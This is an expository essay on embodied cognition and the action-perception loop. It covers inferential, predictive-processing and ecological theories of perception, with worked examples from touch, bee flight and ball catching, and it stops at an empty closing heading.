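# Embodied cognition and the action-perception loop: how agents learn about their environment

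## The loop between acting and sensing, and the question it raises

Embodied cognition is a family of views in psychology, philosophy and robotics which hold that the body beyond the brain matters deeply to how an agent perceives and thinks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* quotes the developmental psychologist Esther Thelen's claim that cognition "arises from bodily interactions with the world". On these views, an agent learns about its surroundings largely by acting on them and sensing what changes. The approach developed in the 1980s in reaction to a cognitive science that modelled the mind on the computer. Its supporters disagree about how the body matters, and much of the disagreement is about whether, and in what sense, an agent's knowledge depends on the body and instruments it acts through.

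### Pressing to find out

Someone who wants to know how soft a sponge is will squeeze it and judge its softness from how much force they use and how far it gives. They also adjust their grip according to what they feel, squeezing harder if nothing gives and more gently if the sponge is about to tear. This cycle, in which an agent's movements change what it senses and what it senses guides its next movements, is the action-perception loop.

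In *An elasticity-curvature illusion decouples cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in active exploration*, Xu, Wang and Gerling (2021) measured how much pressing an object yourself helps you tell it from others. They used a computer model of the fingertip to design three silicone spheres, a small soft one and two larger ones nine times as stiff, that would dent the skin in almost the same way. They asked ten people to tell the spheres apart. When a machine pressed the spheres into a motionless finger, always at the same rate, people were right 46% of the time, which is chance. When they did the pressing themselves, they were right 84% of the time. The area of skin in contact was still much the same for each sphere, but people pressed with about the same force each time, so the finger travelled further into the soft one. They could feel that travel through proprioception, the sense of the position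 and movement of one's own body.

A further condition complicates the result. The finger stayed still, but the machine pressed the softer sphere slowly and the stiffer one quickly, and accuracy rose to 77%, most of the way to what people achieved by pressing with the finger themselves. With the rates swapped, accuracy fell back to 53%, so people were not simply noticing that the rates differed. Xu and colleagues suspect that the speed at which contact spread across the skin gave an illusion of finger movement.

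Sensorimotor coupling is the continuous, two-way dependence between an agent's movements and its sensory input. *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience* (Thompson, 2012) places it between two other levels at which mental life relates to bodily activity: the body's regulation of itself and interaction with other people. A sensorimotor contingency is a regular way in which sensory input changes when the agent moves. For example, the sponge yields by a certain amount under a given pressure, and a table's outline shifts predictably as one walks around it. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, stresses that such regularities are quantifiable. One could calculate the sponge's softness from the pressure and the area the fingers cover.

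Reafference is sensory change caused by the agent's own movement, and exafference is sensory change caused by anything else. The same organ can detect both. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) gives the example of the gravity-sensing organs of jellyfish and other simple animals, which respond to tilt whether the animal's swimming or a wave caused it.

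To explain how an agent might distinguish sensory changes caused by its own movement from those caused by the world (exafference), the physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed in 1950 that the nervous system keeps a copy of the motor command, called an efference copy, and uses it to predict the sensory result of the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) works through the case of an eye that turns 10 degrees to the right while looking at an apple. The image on the retina shifts 10 degrees to the left. The copy contributes +10 and the retina −10, so the sum is zero and the apple looks still. If the apple had also moved 3 degrees to the right, the image would have shifted by only 7, and the remaining +3 would be exafference.

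This subtraction account is probably too simple. People fail to notice when an experimenter shifts the whole scene during an eye movement by up to 30% of the movement's size, so any subtraction would have to be inaccurate. Objects that a viewer is attending to can also seem to jump against a stable background, which a single correction to the whole image could not produce. In rival theories, the efference copy has a different role, such as updating the expected positions of a few important objects. An agent can also use reafference without an efference copy. Sea sponges have no nervous system, but their sensory cilia track the flow of the water they pump. Jékely and colleagues argue that reafferent sensing evolved before internal copies of commands.

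### The picture that embodied theories oppose

On a natural view of the mind, perception comes first, thought second and action last. In an example adapted from Nanay's *Perception, cognition, action*, someone notices an apple, decides to have it and picks it up. Philosophers call this the input-output picture, or the classical sandwich, with thought as the filling. In the more detailed computational version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, the senses turn physical energy into symbols, and the brain transforms the symbols by rules to produce an output, such as a sentence or a three-dimensional percept.

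Those symbols are representations, which are internal states that stand for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. My belief that the keys are on the hook is a representation, because it is wrong if they are in my coat. A dent in the skin of a fingertip is not, because it can't be wrong about anything. Much of the disagreement between embodied theories is about whether perceiving and acting need representations.

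Defenders of the input-output picture accept that movement is useful. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, compares the role they give it to carrying a camera to the right spot, which is necessary for taking the photograph but not part of it. Hurley (2001), in *Perception and Action*, finds two separate assumptions in this picture. One is that causes run mainly one way, from perception to action, and the other is that each is merely a means to the other. On her account, behaviourism kept only the first assumption, and ecological psychology, the school James Gibson founded, kept only the second. Hurley would drop both. So showing that perception and action influence each other continuously does not yet show that perceiving is a kind of acting, though writers on embodiment sometimes move from the first claim to the second rather quickly.

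The opposition is older than the computer. When a child reached for a candle and burned its hand, psychologists of the 1890s saw a stimulus followed by a response. In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), Dewey replied that the episode begins with an act of looking, which already involves moving the eyes and head, and is "a circuit, not an arc". The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the term *Umwelt* for the world as an animal's own senses and movements reveal it. A tick's Umwelt contains little besides the smell of mammals, their warmth and the feel of their skin and hair. In the 1940s, the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued from a close description of experience that a conscious subject is inseparable from its body and from the world.

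### Four E's and three claims

Since about 2006, researchers have usually grouped these theories as "4E" cognition: embodied, embedded, extended and enactive. "Embodied" often covers all four, but it also has a narrower use. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, call a cognitive ability weakly embodied if it consists partly of activity in the brain areas that handle sensing and moving, and strongly embodied if parts of the body outside the brain also belong to it. The weak version is a claim about which brain areas are involved, and a fairly traditional cognitive scientist could accept it.

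Embedded cognition is the claim that thinking depends causally on the thinker's surroundings. For example, children find a quarter of eight more easily when they can push pieces of a pie around than when they only look at them. Extended cognition is the further claim that some of those surroundings are part of the thinking. Most people cannot find the logarithm of a large number unaided, but on the extended view, the person and the calculator together have that ability. Enactivism is the view that cognition arises from, or consists in, an agent's activity in its environment. On this view, seeing a table partly consists in being able to anticipate how its appearance will change as one moves.

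The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro sorts the field differently, by what each theory asks cognitive science to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on embodied cognition sets out his three claims:

- Conceptualization: the properties of an organism's body limit the concepts it can acquire, so that creatures with different bodies would understand their environments differently.
- Replacement: cognitive science should give up notions such as symbol, representation and inference in favour of others that suit embodied agents better.
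- Constitution: the body, and perhaps some of the world, is literally a part of the cognitive system and not just a cause acting on it.

These claims are fairly independent. A symbol-processing brain could have concepts shaped by its body, which would make conceptualization true without supporting replacement. Someone might also regard the hand as part of the system that judges softness and still think that the whole system computes.

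### What role action plays

"Perception depends on action" can mean at least three things, and most of the experiments in this field are hard to interpret without knowing which is meant. Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020) distinguish them in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, a review of the work of the psychologist best known for comparing kittens that walked with kittens that were carried.

A contextual factor changes how something happens but not whether it happens. Pressing the silicone spheres oneself seems to be a contextual factor, since people did best that way but could also tell the spheres apart with a still finger if the pressing rate varied in the right way. An enabling factor is causally necessary. In still water, the bacterium *E. coli* has to swim to detect whether the concentration of a chemical is rising, because a cell that stayed put would encounter no change. A constitutive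 factor is part of what the thing is. Newen and Gallagher illustrate the difference with a car, which needs fuel to run but is still a car when the tank is empty, whereas the motor is part of what makes it a car. Some enactivists think squeezing the sponge is constitutive in this way, so that feeling its softness consists in exploring how it gives, rather than being a result of the squeezing.

Some theorists give action more than one role. In their table of views on perceptual learning, Bermejo and colleagues list Gibson under "contextual" and Noë and his collaborator Kevin O'Regan under "enabling". Yet Noë says outright that knowledge of how movement affects sensation constitutes the ability to perceive. I see no contradiction, because practice may be necessary to acquire a skill, and perceiving may then consist in that skill.

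Experiments can separate a contextual role from an enabling one by removing the movement and testing whether learning still happens. Separating an enabling role from a constitutive one is much harder, because in both cases learning fails without the movement, just as a car won't run without fuel or without a motor. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse extended and enactive theorists of confusing these two roles by treating something that causally supports cognition as part of it. One reply redefines constitution so that a close enough loop of mutual influence between brain, body and environment counts as constitutive. But this weakens the claim. If constitution means only tight mutual causation, the claim is easier to establish, and a traditional cognitive scientist has less to object to. Newen and Gallagher think the dispute will stay unresolved until the parties agree on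 the central concepts.

### What might depend on the body

Even if the role of action were settled, we would still not know which aspect of knowledge depends on the body. It could be how the agent acquires it. Thelen and her colleague Linda Smith followed four infants from three weeks to one year of age as they learned to reach for toys. Gabriel flapped his arms wildly and had to learn to damp the movement, while Hannah was placid and had to learn to produce enough force to lift her arm. Their bodies gave them different problems, so they learned in different ways, but both became able to get the toy, and nothing in the study suggests that they formed different beliefs about where it was.

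The body could also determine which facts an agent can learn. A person's two eyes see the same region across about 135 degrees. Each of a horse's eyes covers 200 degrees or more, and together they take in nearly all of its surroundings, but they overlap across only 65 to 80 degrees. Horses judge depth several times more finely with two eyes than with one. At any given moment, a horse can therefore see things behind it that a person can't, but it has fine depth perception over a narrower region. Movement makes up some of the difference, since a person can turn around. Whether movement could always make up the difference, for any set of sensors, is a question with a partly mathematical answer.

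In the strongest kind of dependence, the body affects the content of what an agent knows. Two agents with access to all the same facts might still grasp them in different terms because their bodies differ. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that the concept *up* comes from having a body that stands erect, and that a spherical creature would lack some human concepts. No such creature is available to test, and evidence about how agents acquire knowledge does little to support the claim. A kitten may have to walk to learn about depth, but what it learns may still be the same fact that a surveyor learns from an instrument.

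Four positions answer this question differently. On the inferential view, sensory input is ambiguous because endlessly many arrangements of surfaces could produce the same retinal image, so the brain must infer the hidden causes of what it senses. According to ecological psychology, the input is not ambiguous, at least for an animal that is free to move, because the changing pattern of stimulation already specifies what is there. Sensorimotor enactivism treats perceiving as the skilled use of sensorimotor contingencies. Life-based enactivism traces cognition to the way living things maintain themselves, and its close relative, radical enactivism, denies that basic forms of cognition involve representations with content.

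They disagree first about whether perception needs inference and representation at all, and then about whether a learner must move itself or could learn as much from the same stimulation without moving. They also disagree about whether a new body or instrument changes what an agent can think or only what it can find out, and about whether a system with no body could know the world.

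## The inferential view: perception as a model of hidden causes

The inferential view starts from a problem in optics, which is that different scenes can produce the same image on the retina. A disc 10 centimetres wide seen from one metre away casts an image the same size as that of a disc one metre wide seen from ten metres away, because image size depends on the ratio of an object's width to its distance. Similarly, a tilted rectangle can project the same outline as a trapezium that faces the viewer, and grey paper in sunlight can reflect as much light as white paper in shadow. Anyone who knows the scene can calculate the one image it produces, but infinitely many scenes could produce that image. Vision scientists call the task of recovering the scene from the image the inverse problem.

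People nevertheless see one definite scene, and usually the right one. Unlike Gibson, inferential theorists think perceivers do this by drawing on knowledge or assumptions about the world.

### Helmholtz and Marr

The German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz worked out a detailed version of this idea in the 1850s and 1860s. He compared a nerve fibre to an insulated telegraph wire. Patton explains in *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology* that each fibre carries information about how strongly something has stimulated it and nothing about the activity of other fibres. Helmholtz concluded that sensations are signs of their causes, not copies. A sensation might resemble its object no more than a written name resembles a person.

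The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes his example of grains of sand. Someone who touches a table with two fingers and feels a grain under each supposes there are two grains. If they press the two fingers together with one grain between them, the same two nerves may produce the same sensations, but the person supposes there is only one. The difference comes from knowing where the fingers are. Helmholtz called such steps unconscious inferences. People don't notice making them, and the resulting appearance often persists even when they know it is misleading.

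In Helmholtz's account, people learn to interpret the signs by moving. When someone runs a finger over an object, the sensations come in the same order whichever finger they use. Helmholtz thought that we learn how things are arranged in space from these unchanging sequences. His rival Ewald Hering thought that the ability to see in depth is inborn and matures, as the ability to run does. So perception could involve inference without depending on movement. Helmholtz needed movement because he also thought that the inferences were learned.

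David Marr, a neuroscientist at MIT, gave the inferential view a computational form in his book *Vision* (1982). He asked what a visual system has to compute, and why the problem can be solved at all, before asking what steps the system follows or how neurons carry them out. He argued that the problem can be solved because the system relies on assumptions that are true of most scenes. To judge depth with two eyes, for instance, it has to find which point in the left image matches which point in the right. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each point should have at most one match, and most surfaces are smooth, so neighbouring points should have similar depths. Using those two assumptions, a program by Marr and Tomaso Poggio could recover depth from pairs of random-dot patterns with no recognisable objects.

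In Marr's theory, the visual system finds edges in the image, then works out the slant and distance of visible surfaces, and finally describes solid objects. This is very close to the input-output picture, and it gives the viewer's own movement no special role. Marr's colleague Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points, not all in one plane, are enough to determine the points' arrangement, apart from a possible reversal in depth. The proof assumes that the points belong to a rigid object and that perspective is negligible. It applies equally whether the object turned or the viewer walked around it.

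### What a sideways step is worth

An inferential theorist can still explain why moving is useful, and can calculate how useful it is. Suppose a patch is either near and small or far and large, and the viewer has no reason to favour either. A sideways step of 10 centimetres changes the direction of something one metre away by almost six degrees, and of something ten metres away by about half a degree. The size of the image shift is imperfect evidence of distance, because the viewer may misjudge the step or the patch may be moving too. So let the probability of a large shift be 0.9 if the patch is near and 0.2 if it is far.

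Bayes' rule gives the probability that the patch is near, given a large shift:

P(near | large) = P(large | near) × P(near) / P(large)

The vertical bar means "given". The chance of a large shift overall is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the probability of "near" after a large shift is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. After a small shift, it falls to 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11.

One can calculate how much a step should reduce the viewer's uncertainty before taking it. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility and Σ means summing over all of them. Two equally likely possibilities give an entropy of 1 bit. A large shift would leave 0.68 bits and a small one 0.50, for an average of 0.60 when weighted by their probabilities. The step is therefore expected to reduce uncertainty by about 0.4 bits. Standing still would not reduce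 it, because the image would look the same in both cases.

The viewer would gain the same 0.4 bits if a trolley carried it 10 centimetres to the side, provided the viewer knew that it had moved and how far. Otherwise, a large shift might just mean that the patch had moved. An efference copy could provide that knowledge, but so could a report from the trolley driver. Action is valuable here as a way of getting evidence. Its role is therefore contextual, or enabling if there is no other way to get the evidence, but never constitutive.

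### Prediction error and precision

Predictive processing is a theory of how a brain might approximate Bayesian inference, since it could hardly apply Bayes' rule to every possible arrangement of surfaces in front of it. In Hohwy's version, set out in *The self-evidencing brain*, each level of the cortex sends the level below a prediction of the input there. The lower level compares this prediction with its actual input and passes up only the difference, the prediction error. The higher level then changes its estimate to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats. Higher levels deal with regularities that change more slowly.

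Not every error deserves the same response. A large error in fog may mean only that it is foggy. The theory therefore gives each error a weight that depends on its precision, which is one divided by the variance, a measure of how widely readings scatter. In the simplest case, with one quantity and bell-shaped uncertainty, the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

K is the precision of the reading divided by the sum of the precisions of the reading and the old estimate. Suppose someone expects a lamp post to be 2 metres away and gets a visual reading of 4 metres. If both have a variance of 1, K is one half and the new estimate is 3 metres. If fog raises the variance of the reading to 4, K falls to 0.2 and the new estimate is 2.4 metres. On this theory, attention means giving more weight to errors that the brain expects to be precise.

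Perception depends heavily on prior expectations. *Distinguishing volumetric content from perceptual presence within a predictive processing framework* argues that many predictive models are compatible with any given input, and that the prior probability of each model helps to choose between them. This is the inverse problem again, but applied to all perceptual experience and not just to depth.

### Free energy, and acting to make predictions true

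Karl Friston, a neuroscientist in London, developed the mathematics behind most current versions of the theory. Its central quantity is variational free energy:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − log p(o)

Here *o* is what the agent observes and *s* is the hidden state of the world. The agent currently assigns the probabilities q(s) to the hidden states, and p(s | o) are the probabilities it should assign after the observation, according to its own model. The divergence, D = Σ q(s) log [q(s) / p(s | o)], measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero only when they match. The last term, −log p(o), is the surprisal, which is high when the observation was improbable under the model.

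An agent can calculate F without knowing the right answer, even though this formula contains it, because F can also be written as Σ q(s) [log q(s) − log p(o, s)]. Here p(o, s) is the generative model, the probability of each hidden state and observation occurring together. This form needs only the agent's current beliefs and its model. Since divergence is never negative, F is never less than the surprisal. An agent that lowers F by changing its beliefs brings them closer to the right ones without having to calculate those first.

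In the patch example, a viewer who still gives even odds to near and far just after a large shift has a free energy F of about 1.24 bits, using base-2 logarithms. When the viewer raises the probability of "near" to 0.82, the divergence falls to zero and F drops to 0.86 bits. Further changes in belief cannot lower F, because 0.86 bits is the surprisal of a large shift.

Lowering surprisal requires action. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* (Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2016) gives the example of a person with a temperature of 39.8 °C. If the person's body came to expect that temperature, the discrepancy would disappear, but the person would not survive for long. They have to bring the temperature down, for example by going to a doctor.

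In Friston's account of how this happens, called active inference, the brain raises an arm by predicting the proprioceptive input that a raised arm would produce. It sends this prediction to the spinal cord instead of calculating commands for the muscles, and reflexes there move the arm until the input matches. According to the theory, the brain also temporarily reduces the precision it gives to the present evidence from the arm. Otherwise, it would simply correct its prediction to "the arm is down".

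Choosing what to do next requires a quantity that looks ahead, since the agent hasn't yet made the observations. This is expected free energy:

G(π) = −I(π) − E[log p(o | C)]

A policy, π, is a possible course of action. I(π) is the information about hidden states that the agent expects to gain from it, and E is an average over the observations the agent expects it to produce. C stands for the agent's preferences, so p(o | C) is high for observations it wants. The agent favours the policy with the lowest G. For the viewer of the patch, I is 0.4 bits for stepping sideways and zero for staying put, so it steps, other things being equal. If its foot would land in a puddle, and its preferences make wet feet half as probable as dry ones, getting wet adds one bit to G while the information gained subtracts only 0.4, so the viewer stays put.

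The formula treats a preference as a kind of expectation, which Hohwy accepts may sound slightly odd. On his account, intending to go to a museum is predicting the sensory input of being there, and the agent then ranks the possible routes by how well they would fulfil that prediction. This has the advantage of covering both curiosity and desire with one quantity, but the drawback that "prediction" no longer means only what the agent thinks will happen.

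### Predicting movements that one does not make

If a brain can compare policies, it must be able to predict the results of movements it never makes. In 2014, the neuroscientist Anil Seth used this idea to explain why a tomato looks like a solid object with a back, although only its front reflects light into the eye. He proposed that the brain's model of the tomato includes how the input would change if the viewer leaned over or picked it up. The more of these possible changes the model covers, the more real and present the tomato seems. A picture of a tomato looks less real because the input from it wouldn't change in the same ways.

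Seth accepted the sensorimotor enactivists' idea that perceivers have a practical mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, and he proposed predictive models to explain what happens in the head when someone exercises it. He also applied these models to synaesthesia, in which someone might see a colour whenever they read a certain letter. They don't usually take the colour to be out in the world, and Seth's explanation is that their model predicts few ways in which moving would change the colour.

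A clear blue sky is a problem for this account because it looks perfectly real but hardly changes when the viewer moves. Seth first responded that whether something looks real may depend on how many changes the model covers compared with how many one would expect for that kind of thing. This may be right, but without an independent measure of what someone expects of a sky, it would be easy to fit the account to any example. Di Paolo (2014), in *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, objects instead that the mastery need not be wholly in the head, and he thinks Seth should shift the emphasis from the brain to what the world contributes.

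### Is the mind sealed off?

People who accept the mathematics disagree mainly about whether it puts the mind inside the head. Hohwy thinks it does. Suppose someone sees a footprint in the snow and concludes that a burglar has been there. The burglar explains the footprint, which is in turn the evidence for the burglar. This circle is harmless until somebody suggests that a hoaxer made the print. Resolving that doubt takes independent evidence, because the belief in the burglar rests on the footprint itself. Hohwy argues that the brain is in the same position with all its sensory input as a whole. It has no evidence independent of that input, and a scientist who stimulated an isolated brain in just the right way would fool it completely.

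Hohwy concludes that a boundary separates inference from hidden causes. It runs through the sensory receptors and the places, mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain delivers its proprioceptive predictions. The muscles, heart and gut are outside it, so in principle they are as hidden from the mind as distant galaxies. Hohwy still thinks the body matters, because a brain has to model its own hands to predict what handling an object will feel like, and so different bodies lead to different predictions. But in his view the body affects what an agent knows only as one more thing the brain models.

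Fabry, in *Transcending the evidentiary boundary*, objects that Hohwy gets his boundary from an analogy. His argument for the boundary does seem to depend heavily on that analogy. People can't prove they are not being deceived, but they could still be in direct contact with the world whenever they are not in fact deceived.

Hohwy also states his case in terms of Markov blankets. The Markov blanket of a part of a system is a set of surrounding variables. Once their states are known, information about anything further out doesn't help predict what the part will do. Hohwy takes the sensory and motor boundary of the nervous system to be the blanket that encloses the mind. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), the philosopher Andy Clark replies that living things have many blankets, one inside another, and that they change over time. A cell has one, and so does the whole animal. A spider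 together with its web is a larger system that keeps itself going. Which boundary matters depends on what one is trying to explain.

In an experiment Clark cites, people read sentences about emotional events more slowly after Botox injections stiffened their faces, which suggests that moving the face normally helps with understanding such sentences. Both sides can agree that the brain uses the face as a source of evidence and still disagree about whether the expression is part of the thinking or only an input to it. Asking whether the face is inside the mind's Markov blanket just repeats the question. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue more generally that philosophical conclusions drawn from Markov blankets depend mostly on extra premises. Hohwy partly concedes this, accepting that there are larger and smaller boundaries and that giving priority to the one around the nervous system takes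 further argument. He suggests choosing the system that best keeps prediction error low in the long run, which he thinks is the nervous system of a whole organism.

Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld go further than Clark and reject the comparison with a scientist. Someone falling downstairs might accurately predict that they are about to break their neck. A good scientist would accept the prediction, but a living thing has to treat it as improbable and do everything it can to get back on its feet. If the brain is a scientist, Bruineberg and colleagues write, it is a "crooked and fraudulent" one, committed in advance to the theory that it is alive. They think the generative model is there to steer the animal towards useful opportunities for action, not to describe the world.

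The example shows that accurate description isn't all a brain is for, but it is less clear that it counts against inference. The formula for expected free energy has separate terms for beliefs about the world and preferences, so a person can correctly believe that they are falling and act on a preference for not falling. People who stress embodiment don't all agree on this either. In *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, Bruineberg groups Clark's earlier work with Hohwy's as a Helmholtzian reading and attributes a separate, cybernetic reading to Seth.

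Clark and Hohwy disagree about what catching a ball shows. Baseball outfielders seem to run so that the ball's image keeps moving along a straight line in their visual field, which saves them from calculating where it will land. Clark had used this as evidence that perception can link an agent to the world without a rich inner model. Hohwy replies that a brain which predicts a straight path and corrects departures from it is still using a model, but one with fewer parameters. He adds that the brain can use such a simple strategy only because it has already modelled so much else about balls, wind and running. But if even this counts as modelling hidden causes, it is hard to say what kind of perception Hohwy would accept as free of inference.

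### Can anyone test it?

Friston's free-energy principle, which says that anything that maintains itself must minimise free energy, attracts a stronger form of the same complaint. In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam fall into step, because each moves the beam slightly. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the beam meets the definition of a Markov blanket, so in Friston's terms each clock "infers" the state of the other. They conclude that Friston's notion of inference is too weak to support Helmholtz's view, since physicists can explain the clocks completely without representations. Critics of the principle can also argue that if two clocks satisfy it, and every animal that stays alive does too, it is hard to see what anyone could observe in an animal that would count against it.

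Defenders of the principle largely accept this. They compare it to the principle of stationary action in physics. Physicists don't test that principle directly, but use it to derive equations for a particular system, such as a pendulum, and test those. Similarly, the free-energy principle is mathematics about what a system needs to persist, and the theories to test are those about mechanisms, such as predictive processing. Clark makes the same distinction. A bacterium might swim towards food by a fixed response to chemicals, without any top-down predictions. It would satisfy the free-energy principle, but predictive processing would be false of it.

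Predictive processing can fail a test. For example, it implies that some neurons should respond to the mismatch between what an animal sees and what its own movement led it to expect, which is one reason researchers have recorded from the visual cortex of running mice. But this defence makes the principle much less useful to Hohwy's side. If the principle is true of a bacterium as well as of a brain that makes predictions, it can't be a reason to think that perceivers infer anything. The case for inference has to rest on the ambiguity of images and on evidence about what brains do.

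## The ecological view: information found by moving

Gibson, the founder of ecological psychology, thought the inverse problem comes from studying the wrong stimulus. The problem concerns a single image in a still eye, whereas animals look around and walk about. In *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* (1966) and *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he argued that the light around a moving animal contains enough information for it to perceive its surroundings without inferring anything.

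### Light around a moving observer

Light arrives at any point in a room from all directions after bouncing off the floor, walls and furniture. Gibson called the resulting pattern the optic array. It exists whether or not anyone is there to see it. When an observer moves, the pattern changes, and this change is called optic flow. To someone walking across a field, the ground seems to stream outwards from the point they are heading for, and nearby grass seems to move much faster than distant trees.

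An invariant is a property of this changing stimulation that stays constant and specifies something in the environment. On flat ground, for example, the horizon is level with the viewer's eyes, so a post whose top appears halfway between its base and the horizon is half the viewer's eye height. As the viewer walks up to the post, its image grows, but the proportion stays at one half.

Gibson held that perceivers pick up invariants directly, without using memory, inference or representations. He thought the inverse problem disappears for a moving observer because scenes that look the same from one place look different from the next. For example, the outlines of the tilted rectangle and the trapezium change differently as the viewer walks past.

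Someone who thinks perception requires inference can accept the geometry and still object that optic flow determines the layout of a scene only under certain assumptions. Ullman's proof, for example, works only for rigid objects. Marr treated such conditions as assumptions of the visual system, but for Gibson they are facts about the places where animals live. An animal can benefit from a fact without assuming it, as a fish benefits from the buoyancy of water.

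Movement also leaves the scale of a scene ambiguous. If everything in the scene were twice as large, twice as far away and moving twice as fast, the flow would be the same. Gibson's followers can reply that an animal often doesn't need to know which of the two scenes it is in.

### Time-to-contact

Suppose an object of width *s* is at distance *d* and approaches the eye at a steady speed *v*. If it is small compared with its distance, the angle it takes up in the visual field, in radians, is roughly:

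θ = s / d

As *d* shrinks, the angle grows at the rate:

θ̇ = sv / d²

Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives:

θ / θ̇ = d / v

An approaching object's angular size divided by the rate at which that angle grows equals its distance divided by its speed. This ratio is called time-to-contact because it is the time until the object arrives. An object 0.5 metres wide, 20 metres away and approaching at 10 metres per second subtends 0.025 radians and grows at 0.0125 radians per second, so the ratio is 2 seconds. An object 1 metre wide, 40 metres away and approaching at 20 metres per second gives the same two values and also arrives in 2 seconds. The viewer can't tell the object's distance or speed from these values, but doesn't need to know either to get out of the way in time.

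The ratio is accurate only if the object keeps its size and approaches at a steady speed. A balloon being inflated also grows in the visual field, but it may not be coming any closer. When an object falling straight towards the viewer is 20 metres away and moving at 10 metres per second, the ratio is 2 seconds. But gravity is speeding the object up, so without air resistance it arrives in about 1.2 seconds.

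### Bees in a corridor

Honeybees' eyes are too close together for them to judge depth well by comparing two views, and they can't adjust their focus for near or far objects. Yet they fly through the middle of narrow gaps. To find out how, Srinivasan, Lehrer and colleagues trained bees to fly to sugar water through a tunnel 40 centimetres long and 12 wide, with vertical stripes on both walls, and filmed them from above (*Range perception through apparent image speed in freely flying honeybees*, 1991).

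When the walls were still, the bees flew down the middle. When one wall moved at 20 centimetres per second in the direction of flight, which slowed its image on the bee's eye, they flew closer to that wall. When the wall moved the opposite way, they kept further from it. When plain grey paper replaced the stripes on one wall, leaving no visible motion on that side, they flew closer to the grey wall.

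These results suggest that a bee steers so that the images of the two walls move across its eyes at the same speed. If a bee flies at 40 centimetres per second and one wall moves in the same direction at 20, the bee passes that wall at only 20. The two image speeds are then equal when the bee is, for example, 4 centimetres from the moving wall and 8 from the still one. The bees' positions agreed well with calculations of this kind, according to *Honeybee Navigation En Route to the Goal*. The bees also stayed in the middle when the stripes on one wall were four times as wide as those on the other, so they were not just balancing how often stripes passed each eye.

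The bee doesn't need to know its own speed, which affects both sides equally, or its distance from either wall. Srinivasan and colleagues describe their bees as estimating distance, but their results fit equally well with a simpler rule of turning away from the side where the image moves faster. The moving wall also shows that image speed reliably indicates distance only when the surroundings are still, as they mostly are where bees live.

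### Running to catch a ball

McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed six skilled catchers, each facing about 50 fly balls from a machine 45 metres away. The balls came straight towards them but landed up to about 10 metres in front of or behind where they stood. The catchers ran at whatever speed kept the tangent of their angle of gaze rising at a steady rate. If the rise sped up, the ball was on course to go over their heads, and if it slowed, the ball would drop in front of them.

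The tangent of the angle is the ball's height above the eye divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. If the tangent rises steadily, it is still positive and finite at the end of the flight. As the ball comes down to eye level, its height falls to zero, and the ratio can stay positive only if the distance falls to zero too, so the fielder and the ball arrive together. The rule works despite air resistance, which can shorten a ball's flight considerably.

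In McLeod and Dienes's experiment, fielders were still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to go. When the ball was launched more steeply, so that it took about four seconds to land instead of three, a fielder covering the same distance ran more slowly. This suggests that fielders don't know in advance where the ball will land, since if they did, they could run there and wait. But nobody asked them to point out the landing place, so they may have known it and not used the knowledge.

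The straight-line strategy that Clark and Hohwy argued about is a rival to this one. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested both strategies, along with the idea that fielders calculate the landing place from a mental model (Brown University, 2010). Twelve college baseball and softball players wearing headsets ran after virtual balls, some of which followed physically impossible paths. All three theories predict similar running for ordinary paths, but on the impossible ones the players ran as they would if they were keeping the tangent rising steadily.

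### Gravity and the size of the ball

More recent evidence suggests that fielders also draw on what they know about balls and gravity. The brain could predict the landing time at the start of a flight if it had that knowledge. Multiplying the ball's distance by the rate at which its angle of elevation rises gives its upward speed, and its distance is its real width divided by the angle it takes up in the visual field. A ball thrown upwards comes back to the same height after twice its upward speed divided by the acceleration of gravity, *g*. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, combine these steps into one formula:

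time remaining = 2 × width × rate of elevation / (g × angular size)

They tested it in virtual reality by changing gravity and the size of the ball by 10%. Eleven people ran after a football launched from 40 metres away. The ball disappeared after 90% of its flight, and they pressed a button when they thought it had returned to eye height. For a flight of 3.5 seconds, someone who used the formula but assumed normal gravity would expect 3.85 seconds when gravity was 10% stronger. If the ball was 10% larger than they assumed, they would expect about 3.2 seconds, because it would look closer than it was.

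As predicted, people overestimated the time when gravity was stronger and underestimated it when the ball was larger, though by less than if they had relied wholly on the usual values. The second error is hard to explain if they relied on time-to-contact alone, because the ball's width cancels out of θ / θ̇. But they could no longer see the ball when they pressed the button, so they may have used knowledge that they would have ignored if it had stayed in view.

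That objection doesn't apply to how people ran, because gravity changed their paths while the ball was still visible. A simulated fielder that steered by optical variables alone could not reproduce these changes, even with extra adjustable settings. Aguado and López-Moliner's model could, with a weight of about 0.19 on ordinary gravity and the rest on the simulated gravity. Under ordinary gravity, the two models are nearly indistinguishable, which may be why Fink's experiment seemed to favour the simpler one.

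This counts against the claim that fielders use only the optical variables in the running rule. It is weaker evidence that they make inferences from a stored value of *g*. Fielders have spent their lives under the same gravity, and their way of running may simply suit it. Aguado and López-Moliner mention both possibilities, and their data don't distinguish between them.

### Seeing what one can do

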